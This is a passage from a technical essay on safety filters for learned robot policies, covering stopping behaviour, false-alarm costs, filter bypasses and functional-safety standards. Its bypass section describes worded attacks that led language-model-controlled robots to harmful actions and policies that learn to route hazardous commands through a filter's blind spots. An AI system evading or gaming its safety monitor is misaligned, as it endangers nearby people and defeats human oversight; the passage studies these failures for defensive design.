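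It is better for a humanoid robot to stop without falling. Agility Robotics' Digit has a category 1 stop that keeps its motors powered until it has stopped without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit's safety controller meets PL d, but that rating does not cover balancing. Ding and colleagues could use standard methods to estimate the failure rate of their light curtain and safety controller, but they had no failure rate for the software that keeps the G1 standing.

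A humanoid also cannot always stop as soon as it receives the signal. If one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step, and braking too hard can topple it. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response at about 1.1 seconds, in which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.8 metres. That figure assumes a working wireless link. If the link fails, the robot may wait up to 192 milliseconds before it begins to stop on its own, which raises the total to about 1.3 seconds and the distance to 2 metres. The light curtain would then have to stand farther from the robot than the shorter side of its 3-by-1.5-metre workspace, and farther still if the robot might be walking towards the curtain. In 12 trials with the link interrupted, the G1 stopped in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and never fell.

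The stopping movement itself can cause a collision. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave a G1 humanoid a fallback that brings it to a standing pose with both arms raised, regardless of its surroundings. When they triggered the fallback in simulation at evenly spaced moments during a conveyor task, about 28 percent of the stops ended in a collision or a fall. Typically, the robot was standing still while picking up or putting down an object, and its arms hit something as they rose.

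They therefore trained a network to predict whether a stop would succeed from the current state, so that the robot can stop while it is still safe to do so. On five new runs of the real robot, with the stops simulated, the network recognised 94 percent of the unsafe states but also flagged 30 percent of the safe ones as unsafe. In simulation, the share of unsafe states it caught fell from 89 to 75 percent when ground friction was higher, because the robot tripped in ways that were not in the training data.

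Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, can step out of a person's way, stand still or sit down, depending on what its sensors detect, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). Sitting down is sensible because a seated robot has less far to fall, but it takes time. Four-legged robots also need room to stop. In *Emergency Stop Procedures*, the manual for its RBQ robot, Rainbow Robotics tells users to allow about a metre on flat ground and more on slopes. ISO is drafting a standard for actively balanced robots such as these.

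### Braking along the intended path

A robot arm on a bench can usually stop without falling, but it still has to finish its task afterwards. A policy trained on demonstrations is reliable only in situations similar to them. Suppose a barrier filter pushes the arm 10 centimetres sideways to avoid a person's hand. None of the demonstrations included that position, and the wrist camera now shows the shelf from an unfamiliar angle, so the policy's next command may be worse than the last. The filter corrects that command too, and the arm moves even farther from the situations in the training data.

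PACS avoids this by changing the arm's speed but not its path. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs are much the same whether the arm is moving slowly or quickly. The real arm uses the first six commands of each chunk, about 0.2 seconds of motion, and then gets a new chunk. PACS turns these commands into a smooth trajectory in about 5 milliseconds.

The filter then works like other backup filters, with braking along the path as the backup, and checks 1,000 times a second. Each check compares the space the arm would sweep with every place the person could reach in the same time. If a hand can move at 2 metres per second and the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, the hand could be anywhere within 40 centimetres of where it is now. If the two regions overlap, the arm brakes.

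For tasks that involve touch, PACS allows the regions to overlap as long as the arm's kinetic energy stays below a limit. In a task where the arm takes blocks from a person's hand, the limit is 0.265 joules if the hand can move freely and 0.014 joules if the arm could clamp it. For an arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kilograms, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.31 and 0.07 metres per second.

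Römer and colleagues tested PACS on a real robot arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a person's hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Average task success was 80 percent with PACS and 79 percent without it. The arm violated its safety limits 56 percent of the time without PACS and never with it. A violation meant that the arm could have touched the person with too much energy, not that it did. In the sorting task, the arm succeeded in 80 percent of runs with PACS and 43 percent with a control barrier function, which often pushed the arm into positions the policy could not recover from.

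In simulation, PACS again did better than the barrier filter, succeeding in about 70 percent of runs compared with 4 percent. But the policy's original controller, with no protection, succeeded in 91 percent. Success was also 70 percent when the safety stops were off but the policy's commands were still translated into joint movements, so the translation caused most of the difference between PACS and the original controller.

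Like the guarantees of other computed filters, PACS's guarantee depends on a known limit to the sensor error. It also assumes a top speed for the person. PACS cannot get the arm past a stationary obstacle, so if someone leaves a toolbox in the arm's path, the arm stops in front of it and waits.

### Training the policy for detours

For the robot to get past the toolbox, the filter has to change its path, and the policy has to continue from wherever the detour ends. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) prepares the policy for this by training it on more varied demonstrations. The paper's method, InteR-VLA, leaves collision avoidance to a control barrier function at run time.

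In the tests, two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, controlled a real arm that had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always in the direct path. Each policy learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations and 150 additional ones, which came from one of three sets. In the baseline set, the arm also took the direct path. In the "varied" set, people guided it along curved paths or to the left or right, with nothing in the way. In the "avoidance" set, they guided it around or over an obstacle. The table gives the share of 20 runs per entry in which the robot finished the task without a collision.

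| Demonstrations and filter | Sponge, π0.5 (%) | Sponge, GR00T (%) | Drawer, π0.5 (%) | Drawer, GR00T (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct, with filter | 5 | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| Varied, with filter | 65 | 75 | 75 | 70 |
| Avoidance, with filter | 75 | 75 | 90 | 90 |

With the filter alone, the robot was safe but often could not complete its task. The varied demonstrations restored much of its ability even though they contained no obstacles to avoid, which is useful when the obstacles aren't known in advance. Every policy had 200 demonstrations, so the amount of data does not explain the improvement. Avoidance demonstrations for the sponge task also helped with the drawer task, where a mixed set gave 65 percent safe success, compared with 5 percent for direct demonstrations alone.

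Huang and colleagues also give a short proof of when additional demonstrations help. Let p₀ be the distribution of situations in the ordinary demonstrations, p_ν the distribution in the new ones, and p_S the distribution that the robot meets with the filter on. If the new demonstrations make up a fraction β of the data, the distance D between the combined data and the filtered robot's situations satisfies

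D(combined, p_S) ≤ (1 − β) D(p₀, p_S) + β D(p_ν, p_S).

If the new demonstrations are closer than the old ones to the situations the filtered robot encounters, adding them brings the whole data set closer to those situations. The proof doesn't show whether a given set of demonstrations meets this condition, or how much task success will improve if it does.

The training did not remove the need for the filter. With the filter off, the π0.5 policy trained on varied demonstrations avoided collisions in 80 percent of sponge runs, and the policy trained on avoidance did so in 65 percent. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50 and 35 percent. With the filter on, the main test had no collisions in 240 runs, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1.2 percent. However, the obstacles stood still, so the test provides little evidence about how well the filter would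 avoid a person's moving hand.

### The cost of a false alarm

How much time a false alarm wastes depends on the fallback it triggers. The 290 needless refusals an hour estimated for Safe-Guard waste only about seven minutes because each retreat is short. If a person had to spend one minute resetting the arm after each refusal, an hour's work would require almost five hours of resets.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms a monitor can afford when each alarm stops the attempt and starts a new one. If a share *p* of attempts would fail, and the monitor detects every failure, stopping saves time as long as the false-alarm rate stays below

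f* = (p / (1 − p)) × (time saved per failure) / (time lost per false alarm).

Suppose 14 percent of attempts fail by reaching a 22-second time limit, a successful attempt takes 10 seconds, and a reset takes a minute. Spotting a failure at the start saves 22 seconds. A false alarm halfway through a good attempt loses about 78 seconds, because the robot needs a reset and a new attempt, which may also fail. Stopping attempts early therefore saves time overall only if false alarms interrupt fewer than (0.14/0.86) × 22/78, or about 4.6 percent, of good attempts.

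In the paper's experiments, the limit was between 2.0 and 3.3 percent even for an ideal detector. A real monitor tuned for 5 percent false alarms added the equivalent of one extra reset for every 12 completed tasks. The real monitors came out ahead on standard measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but in 15 comparisons of total cost, none did better than never stopping.

These losses do not include injuries. If a stop may prevent a serious burn, a far higher false-alarm rate is worth accepting. But operators notice every lost minute and rarely learn that a stop prevented an injury, so they are strongly tempted to loosen the threshold. Simulations by Sun and colleagues suggest that doing so could leave many more unsafe states undetected. Moving from the strictest setting to the loosest reduced the share of safe states flagged from 38 percent to 1.1 percent, but raised the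 share of unsafe states missed from 0.6 percent to 18.5 percent, about 30 times as many.

Waiting for more evidence also reduces false alarms, but it uses up stopping distance. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps false alarms below a preset bound and triggers a fallback once enough evidence has accumulated. Its designers can raise the threshold early in a run to avoid needless alarms, but this slows detection. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) expresses the same trade-off as a sum of the false-alarm rate and a penalty for late detection, with a weight that the designer chooses. The right weight depends on the robot, because the warehouse robot travels 60 centimetres during an extra half-second of waiting, while the same delay may do no harm with a stationary arm.

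Making the robot's first response less disruptive is usually a better way to handle false alarms than loosening the threshold. The robot can slow down on weak evidence and come to a full stop only on strong evidence. Slowing down disrupts the task little if the alarm is false, and shortens the stopping distance if it is real.

### Fallbacks and the four positions

Learned filters raise the most false alarms, so they have the greatest need for a fallback that causes little disruption. On a workbench, an 8 percent false-alarm rate is tolerable if the robot makes a short retreat after each alarm, but not if it stops and needs a manual reset. The published miss rates of learned filters also leave out part of the risk, because a test on stored examples counts a hazard as caught when the filter flags it, even if the robot could no longer have stopped in time.

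The fallback is the strongest argument for computed filters. PACS lets the arm continue only after verifying a way to stop, so the arm always has a stopping manoeuvre available, as long as the assumptions about sensors and speeds hold. A barrier function that only adjusts commands does not guarantee a fallback when no permitted command exists.

The most dependable fallback for a fixed arm is a safety circuit that cuts the power and applies the brakes, because the arm then needs no working software to stay still. A humanoid needs software to balance and can fall when its power is cut, so engineers must either trust balancing software that has no established failure rate or keep people out of the range of a fall. The second option rules out most of the work that humanoids are supposed to do beside people.

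Combining safety layers creates conflicts between their fallbacks. Suppose a filter is backing the arm off a trapped hand when a colleague presses the emergency stop. This cuts the power and locks the brakes with the hand still underneath. The emergency stop should still take priority, because nobody can be sure in the moment that the filter is working. The arm therefore needs a way for people to release the brakes and lift it by hand.

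## How a filter can be bypassed and how designs prevent it

Every fallback depends on the filter checking the command. Kim and colleagues want guardrails to be "non-bypassable", meaning that everything the policy proposes must pass through them before reaching the motors. A bypass is any way around that requirement, including a check that still runs but no longer has an effect. Some bypasses are deliberate attacks, but the best-measured kind comes from workers trying to get their work done.

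### A filter that nobody connected

In research code, a filter is often a function that the control program calls. If the person setting up the robot leaves out the call, the robot still runs, perhaps slightly faster. Gupta notes that the script for running OpenVLA on a robot sends commands to the motors without checking that they are within bounds, and that the safety step in the LeRobot library is "easy to omit".

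A better design prevents the robot from moving without the filter, an approach already used with gate switches. A drive with safe torque off needs an enable signal before it can turn the motor. If only the filter's hardware can supply that signal, the robot will not move when the filter is missing, and the installer will notice at once.

A filter that controls only the enable signal can still be bypassed, because the policy's computer could send commands to the drives over another cable while the signal is on. The commands must therefore also pass through the filter, with no other connection between that computer and the drives. To check this at start-up, the policy's computer can send a command for a small, harmless joint movement that the filter is set to refuse. If the joint moves, the robot stays locked.

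### Inputs that mislead the policy and the filter

A dirty lens can blind two monitors, and people can also mislead them deliberately by altering the camera's view or the wording of an instruction. In research cited by Or, worded attacks led robots controlled by language models to take harmful actions. He also cites RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plans against safety rules for its surroundings and reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92 percent to below 2.5 percent. A separate check can therefore block unsafe plans even when a worded attack succeeds against the policy, but a check on plans does not catch a badly aimed movement.

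Filters that work only from distances and speeds have an advantage because they never receive the instruction, so its wording cannot change how they check an action. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* has only part of this advantage, because an instruction that directs the policy's attention to the wrong object can also change what the filter protects.

Misleading images are harder to defend against, because most filters need cameras to find people. One defence is to monitor the world model's prediction errors. *When World Models Lie* tested this with a simulated car that entered a slippery area, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as the world model expected. The gap between prediction and image grew, and the filter using it steered the car away in time. Another filter, which measured disagreement among several predictions, raised no alarm because they were all wrong in the same way,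 and the car crashed.

This defence can fail if the camera consistently shows a false scene, because the prediction may still match the image. A laser scanner wired directly to the filter provides an independent check. When the scanner and camera disagree, the filter should use the reading that shows the nearer obstacle, although this causes more false alarms.

### Altered software and faulty updates

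Anyone who takes over the policy's computer can switch off a filter that runs on it. A routine update that overwrites a settings file can do the same by accident. Running the filter on a separate processor limits the damage if that processor accepts only proposed commands from the policy's computer. An intruder on the policy's computer can then change the proposed commands but not how the filter checks them.

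The filter's own thresholds, speed limits and network weights also need protection against corruption, which European machinery law requires. Whoever approves a configuration can add a cryptographic signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. At start-up, the filter checks the signature and withholds the enable signal if even one digit has changed. A version number in the signed file prevents anyone from reinstalling an old configuration with a known fault. However, a signature shows who approved a setting, not whether it is correct, so an engineer who types a minimum distance of 0.04 metres instead of 0.4 can still sign the mistake.

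A filter's miss rate depends on the policy it supervises, so it makes sense to sign the two as a pair. A retrained policy would then not run until someone approved the new combination. Developers who retrain often would find this tiresome and might sign new pairs without testing them.

A filter can also freeze, so it sends a regular pulse, called a heartbeat, to a separate timing circuit that stops the robot if the pulses stop. If the filter sends a pulse every 10 milliseconds and the circuit allows three missed pulses, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 3 centimetres before it starts to brake. The filter should send each pulse only after completing a check, because a separate routine could keep sending pulses after the checking had frozen. For a humanoid, the circuit should trigger a controlled stop instead of cutting power.

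### Safeguards that workers defeat

People often disable safeguards that slow them down. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey from 2020 to 2022 in which the 839 respondents, mostly workplace-safety professionals, estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2 percent of the machines in the companies they knew. This included 17.2 percent of machines where workers defeated the safeguard only for certain tasks and 10 percent where it was permanently disabled, which also endangers people who do not know it is disabled.

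These figures are estimates from respondents whom DGUV recruited through trade fairs, seminars and social media, so people who worry about the problem may be overrepresented. According to Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, the only systematic investigation so far is *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), for which Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues questioned about 1,000 experts and examined about 200 machines. The full German text from DGUV gives an average estimate that almost 37 percent of safeguards were bypassed, based on answers collected in 2004.

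The two studies show no clear decline in defeating where they are most comparable. The older study's 37 percent covers metalworking, while the newer survey's 27 percent covers all industries. For wood and metal companies alone, the newer estimate is 39.6 percent of machines. Still, 57.3 percent of the newer survey's respondents believed that defeating had become rarer over the previous decade.

Saving time was the main motive for defeating safeguards in 2004, when 43 percent of the reasons people gave concerned faster work, time pressure or higher output. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* mainly attributes the practice to machine designs whose guards hinder maintenance, set-up or cleaning. In the newer survey, 63.3 percent of respondents named troubleshooting as a task for which workers defeat safeguards. Most of the affected machines were recently built, according to DGUV's notice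 on the 2006 study, so old equipment does not explain the problem. A small British study, HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, found that managers and operators of computer-controlled machine tools regarded the practice as normal.

How often workers defeat a safeguard also depends on its type. Among the newer respondents, 45.4 percent said that workers often or permanently defeat movable guards, such as interlocked gates. Only 14.9 percent said this of light barriers, pressure mats and two-hand controls, which DGUV says people find less of a hindrance.

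A quarter of respondents knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French notice on the survey, reports about 10,000 resulting injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal. Respondents reported accidents in 36.8 percent of the companies where managers tolerated defeated safeguards, compared with 17.9 percent of the others. Tolerance may not fully explain this difference, because managers are also more likely to know about a defeated safeguard where there are many.

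Workers could be even more tempted to bypass a learned filter than a gate, because the filter's false alarms are frequent and raising its threshold leaves no visible trace on the machine. So the first protection is a filter that rarely interrupts safe work, and the second is a legitimate way to do awkward jobs. *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks* suggests letting a machine run with restricted performance while its guards are open, and fitting individually coded switches that a dummy part is less likely to fool. A robot could similarly have a slow maintenance mode that ends automatically after half an hour. The time limit matters because, as DGUV warns, people do not always undo a bypass made for a rare task.

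Logs make the remaining bypasses visible. Or proposes a record of each movement that includes the software versions and the reason for the decision. The log should also record every threshold change and every period with the filter off. The drives can count their own running time as a cross-check. If they ran for eight hours and the filter's log covers only six, the robot moved unchecked for two hours.

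A log has to be short enough for someone to read, because a manual override could easily go unnoticed in a long one. Gupta's monitor, for example, recorded 1,847 speed violations in 200 simulated runs of a single policy.

### Policies that learn the filter's blind spots

A policy can learn to bypass a filter without anyone intending it. Refusals waste time, so developers want the policy to cause fewer of them. Kim and colleagues, for example, want policies to learn not to propose actions that the gates will reject. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains for this with an "anticipation loss", which encourages the policy to propose actions close to the filter's corrected ones. This makes the policy safer around hazards the filter recognises, but when the filter misses a hazard, it leaves the action unchanged and the loss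 does not penalise the policy.

The invented robot's policy proposes 100 hazardous commands, of which the filter refuses 92 and misses 8. Training might eliminate all 92 but lead the policy, in a quarter of those cases (23), to switch to a different hazardous movement that the filter passes. The number of hazardous commands reaching the motors would then rise from 8 to 31, even though the drop in refusals from 92 to zero would look like a great success.

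*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns of the same effect in learned predictions, where optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines this mathematically. Let J(π) be the total reward that policy π really earns on average, and Ĵ(π) the total that the world model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

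Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′) but J(π) < J(π′).

The model ranks the policy that is actually worse above the better one. The paper proves that if the set of possible policies is large enough, this happens with every model except those that rank all policies in their true order and trivial ones that rank them all equally. It can still happen when the choice is restricted to a finite list. If small errors are acceptable, though, the model can be trusted within a "safe horizon", which favours filters that predict only a short way ahead.

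The theorem shows that a misleading pair of policies exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. The theorem also concerns total reward. Many safety critics track the worst moment instead, so it applies to them only by analogy.

A filter with better predictions would still misjudge some actions. Shan and colleagues retrained Safe-Guard using the true outcome from the simulator instead of a predicted one. Its balanced accuracy was 97.9 percent on their 300-question benchmark but only 89.9 percent on the policy's own proposals.

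Two papers also support training with the filter on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and used with the same filter can still reach the best performance that safety allows. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extend the idea to contests between two robots. Both results assume a perfect filter with no blind spots to exploit.

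Wu and colleagues also tested an imperfect learned filter in simulated matches between four-legged robots. A robot lost if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. In the first version of the game, policies trained with the filter avoided these violations in 90.0 percent of matches, compared with 84 to 92 percent for four kinds of policy that received the same filter only after training. In the second version, the figures were 87.9 percent and 69 to 77 percent. Training with the filter therefore did not make these robots less safe overall, and it made them considerably safer in the second version.

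The rules of the game may explain this, since a violation loses the match whether or not the filter predicted it. The policy therefore gains nothing by finding hazards that the filter misses. Developers of other robots could copy this by scoring the policy on what physically happens and by counting hazards with a second detector that is not used in training.

### How the safeguards compare

| Bypass | Learned filter | Computed filter | Hard-wired interlock |
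|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody connects it | Robot runs unchecked unless the filter controls the enable signal | Same as for a learned filter | Robot does not start |
| Misleading inputs | Vulnerable to false images, and to wording if it reads instructions | Usually ignores wording, but needs correct positions | Ignores images and wording |
| Altered or faulty software | Code, settings and network weights all need protection | Code and settings need protection, but people can review the limits | Has no software to alter |
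| Workers disable it | Frequent false alarms create a strong temptation | Wide margins create a temptation to narrow them | Movable guards are the type workers defeat most often |
| Policy learns its blind spots | Vulnerable, and nobody knows all the blind spots | Vulnerable to hazards missing from its list and errors in its model | The policy cannot influence the switch |

An interlock resists every software fault in the table, but a worker can still defeat it by hand. Filters can be bypassed more easily and in more ways, but if a filter controls the enable signal and keeps a protected log, people can at least tell that somebody has switched it off.

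### Tests under deliberate pressure

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closest to testing a learned filter under deliberate pressure on a physical robot. A four-legged Unitree Go2 robot played against a person trying to beat it. With the filter, it avoided violations in 8 of 10 trials as attacker and 9 of 10 as defender. The best unfiltered policy avoided them in 6 of 10 trials as attacker. Another unfiltered policy had no violations as defender, but only because it stayed out of the person's way, and it never won.

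The combined result of 17 out of 20 trials is compatible with a true rate from about 64 to 95 percent. Trackers attached to the robot and the person supplied their positions, so the trials did not test what happens when cameras are misled. The policy and the filter also ran on the same onboard computer. Above all, the person was trying to win a game, not looking for weaknesses in the filter.

Most tests on real arms have involved no opponent. In those by Huang and colleagues, for example, the obstacles stood still. Researchers do not seem to have published a trial in which people who knew how a learned filter worked tried to get hazardous commands past it on a physical arm, or one in which a policy was trained against the filter and both were then run on a real robot. Such a trial could use a dummy instead of a person and count contacts with a sensor that the filter does not use. Figures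 on how often workers switch off robot filters also seem to be missing, so the rates at which workers disable machine guards are the nearest available guide.

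## How functional-safety standards treat learned components

Even if a filter has a measured miss rate, a safe fallback and no known bypass, a robot maker must show, often to an independent certifier, that it meets a functional-safety standard before counting it as protection for people. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls. Engineers wrote both with switches, sensors and conventional programs in mind, and trained networks fit them badly.

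### What a certifier examines

A certifier examines how often a device's parts break, whether the device detects its own faults, and how the developers worked. The Norwegian company Sonair (2026) has published the certificate for its ultrasonic sensor, issued by the certification body exida. One entry, "random capability", concerns hardware failures, and another, "systematic capability", means that the design process met the requirements for SIL 2 and PL d.

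General Monitors' *Safety Manual FL4000H and FL4000 Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detectors* (2009) gives the hardware figures for a product that contains a neural network. The network helps the detector tell fires from lightning, welding and reflected sunlight. On average, the detector develops a dangerous fault that its self-tests miss 6.45 × 10⁻⁹ times an hour, and one that they catch 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour. A technician tests it every 90 days, so a missed fault lasts 1,080 hours on average before anyone finds it, and a repair takes 4 hours. The probability that the detector is out of order when a fire starts is therefore

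6.45 × 10⁻⁹ × (1,080 + 4) + 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ × 4 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 58,000, which agrees with the manual.

This low figure depends on the self-tests, which check critical parts every second and the optical path every two minutes. More than 99 percent of failures are either harmless or detected, which meets the 99 percent minimum that IEC 61508 sets for SIL 3 when a device with a microprocessor has no second channel.

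The calculation includes failures caused by broken parts but not the network's classification errors. If the network misclassified 1 percent of fires as sunlight, the detector would fail nearly 600 times as often as calculated.

Nobody can calculate how often a programmer will make a mistake, so certifiers deal with design faults by examining the development process. Sometimes they certify only the process. The German testing company TÜV SÜD (2026), for example, certified the process that Pilz, a maker of safety controllers, uses to develop systems up to SIL 3.

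Much of this process consists of tracing requirements to code and tests. For example, developers might write down the requirement that an arm must stop if it exceeds 250 millimetres per second. A reviewer can follow this requirement to the line of code that compares the speed with the limit, and then to tests at 249 and 251 millimetres per second. The developers also have to justify any code that serves no requirement.

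### Why nobody can trace a requirement to a weight

Safe-Guard has 1.7 million parameters, and no reviewer could identify the ones that recognise a hand. The main document on this problem is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It separates the program that runs a network from the parameters that training produces. Developers can verify the program, its libraries and its compiler much as they verify other software. But a neural network's parameters determine what it recognises as a hazard, and they are often too complex for anyone to understand, analyse and verify.

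The report lists several obstacles to verification, including the lack of an advance specification, limited test coverage, and the difficulty of separating one behaviour from another. Because behaviours are hard to separate, developers have to repeat every test after a correction. For example, retraining Safe-Guard to recognise gloved hands may also change its output for slipping mugs. In a conventional program, an engineer can repair one module and retest only the parts that depend on it.

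The missing specification is harder to remedy. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) call it a paradox that machine learning is most useful where nobody can write an exact specification, for example of what a human looks like. They regard the training data as the specification. If so, Safe-Guard's specification for knives is 126 examples of a sharp object near a hand or an animal, which a reviewer would probably not accept as complete.

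Some standards forbid AI in safety functions, according to TR 5469. Others do not cover it. TR 22100-5, a report on machine learning in machinery (ISO, 2021), explicitly excludes safety systems with AI, such as safety-related sensors, from its scope.

### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. ISO/IEC (2024) proposes the usage levels in this table to show how much scrutiny each use needs. The robot examples do not come from TR 5469.

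| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example with a robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make automatic decisions | A learned filter is the only protection against cutting a hand |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but makes no automatic decisions | A network looks for signs of wear in the brakes |
| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can make automatic decisions | A model writes code for the stop function |
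| B2 | Helps with development, but the function makes no automatic decisions | A model writes code for a diagnostic display |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned filter changes how often the stop circuit has to act |
| D | Lies outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A learned filter runs on a separate computer, with no influence on the stop circuit |

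The technology class describes how well engineers can verify the AI. In Class I, existing functional-safety standards are enough. In Class II, they are not, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce risk enough. In Class III, no known methods do so. One product can contain several classes. For example, the code library that runs a network may be Class I while the network itself is Class II or III.

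A learned filter that serves as the safety function itself is at level A1. Its class probably depends on how narrow its task is. A network that only detects people inside a marked zone might qualify as Class II, because engineers can describe the zone, the lighting and the people, then test many combinations. Safe-Guard has a broader task, covering hazards from slips to knives, and it detected only 44 percent of gradual slips when its training had included none. It looks more like Class III, and the report gives no method for using Class III components at level A1.

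If the robot also has a conventional stop circuit, and the filter only prevents some of the situations in which that circuit would have to act, the filter can reduce the demand on the circuit. ISO/IEC use a change in the demand on a safety system as their example of level C. The filter could also increase that demand if its false alarms lead people to reach in and help the arm.

A Class III filter has no route at level C either, but at level D existing methods are enough for all three classes. The maker therefore has to show that the stop circuit works properly however often the filter errs. In practice, this means following the functional-safety engineers' rule of giving the filter no credit. The AI may keep learning during operation only at level D.

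In principle, a computed filter is easier to justify under these standards because engineers choose its equations and limits themselves. TR 5469 treats this as Class I when the model is simple. But if a neural network supplies the position of a person's hand, that network needs its own classification, probably Class II or III.

The testing company Nemko notes that TR 5469 has no quantitative mapping from AI to safety integrity levels (SILs). A maker with a Class II filter would know that it needs additional evidence, but not how much more SIL 2 requires than SIL 1.

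### The planned specification TS 22440

ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Unlike a technical report, which only informs, a technical specification can contain requirements, so a manufacturer can claim to meet it and a certifier can check the claim.

ISO/IEC registered the first part of TS 22440 as a project in May 2024. The latest step in ISO/IEC's listing for the third part is the end of the comment period on its committee draft, on 11 April 2026. National standards bodies comment on a committee draft before the final vote. In April 2026, Kurzidem and colleagues called TS 22440 the most promising upcoming standard but said that nobody could use it yet.

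The subject is the same as in TR 5469. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's description of the first part, lists the same three uses and says the document is meant to be used with existing functional-safety standards. Unlike TR 5469, which describes options, the first part would set requirements for processes, methods, techniques and architectures. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the second part says that experts in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together, which may make certifiers more willing to accept it. It is unclear whether the series will include a route for Class III components. If it does not, it will mainly help makers of narrow detectors.

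### How cars and aircraft handle untrusted functions

Car makers can already apply ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It extends two existing standards to AI: ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with misjudgements. Each project has to build its own argument for why its AI is safe, and keep re-evaluating that argument while the cars are in use. The document contains no fixed list of properties that make a network safe enough because, according to ISO, AI has too many applications and the technology is changing too quickly.

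TÜV Rheinland (2026) completed its first certification under this document in August 2026, for the management processes of a development centre at the Chinese car maker Dongfeng. The certification is useful evidence that an organisation can follow the method, but it does not certify any network as safe. The document is still changing. In February, ISO (2026) listed proposals for separate parts on definitions and general requirements.

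Kurzidem and colleagues applied the same method to a factory robot. Their network has to distinguish people from driverless transport vehicles, so that the arm stops for people but keeps working when a vehicle passes. They first set a rough requirement that a forceful collision with a person must be improbable, and then describe the conditions in which the system has to work. For example, people walk at up to 1.6 metres per second and move their arms and legs at up to 2 metres per second. The developers then collect data, train and test the network, look for the causes of its errors, and repeat these steps until they have enough evidence.

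Aircraft engineers can use a complex function without verifying it. Under ASTM F3269, ASTM International's standard practice for run-time assurance, an untrusted function may control the aircraft while a trusted monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with set limits. If the aircraft is about to cross a limit, a switch hands control to a trusted recovery function. Developers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, which can be far simpler than the function they supervise. Auto GCAS has a similar structure.

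This arrangement suits a robot's policy well when a simple monitor can detect the hazard, such as excessive speed or a gripper too close to the table. It does not help with a slipping mug or a turning knife, which no simple monitor can detect. Nor does it help a learned filter serve as the monitor, because developers have to verify the monitor. The method for cars does allow a learned component to be assigned a safety requirement, but the maker has to work out what evidence is sufficient.

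### Learned detectors with safety certificates

The flame detector shows that a product with a learned detector can be certified above SIL 2. FM Approvals, an American certification body, certified the FL4000H to IEC 61508, and General Monitors lists it at SIL 3. The certification covers flame detection in a "low demand" system, one that has to act no more than about once a year. MSA Safety (2024), which now sells the detector, still lists it as suitable for SIL 3 and shows the neural network as a step between the infrared sensors and the alarm.

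This precedent offers limited support for using a filter on a robot, because the network detects one physical phenomenon from the signals of four infrared sensors, whereas a robot's filter receives images of a cluttered bench. A filter on a busy robot would also have to act many times an hour, and for such functions IEC 61508 limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead of the probability of failure at each demand.

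Certified systems that detect people have not reached the same level. The HAND GUARD system on Altendorf's table saws uses cameras and a trained network to find hands near the blade, and lowers the blade beneath the table within a fraction of a second. Altendorf (2022) reports that BGHM, the German accident insurer for the wood and metal industries, certified the system on the condition that it work at hand speeds of up to 2 metres per second, meet PL c, and detect hands with appropriate reliability.

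The saw's blade will not start unless the system detects both of the operator's hands. The accident insurers' research institute, IFA, tested the system with different skin colours, dirt, tattoos, lighting and hand positions. The system passed, but IFA (2024) classed it as an assistance system, not a protective device, so the saw must keep its ordinary blade guard. Altendorf, the maker, still called it a safety assistance system in *HAND GUARD* (2026). Neither Altendorf nor IFA gives a rate of missed hands, so the PL c rating presumably describes the control system around the network.

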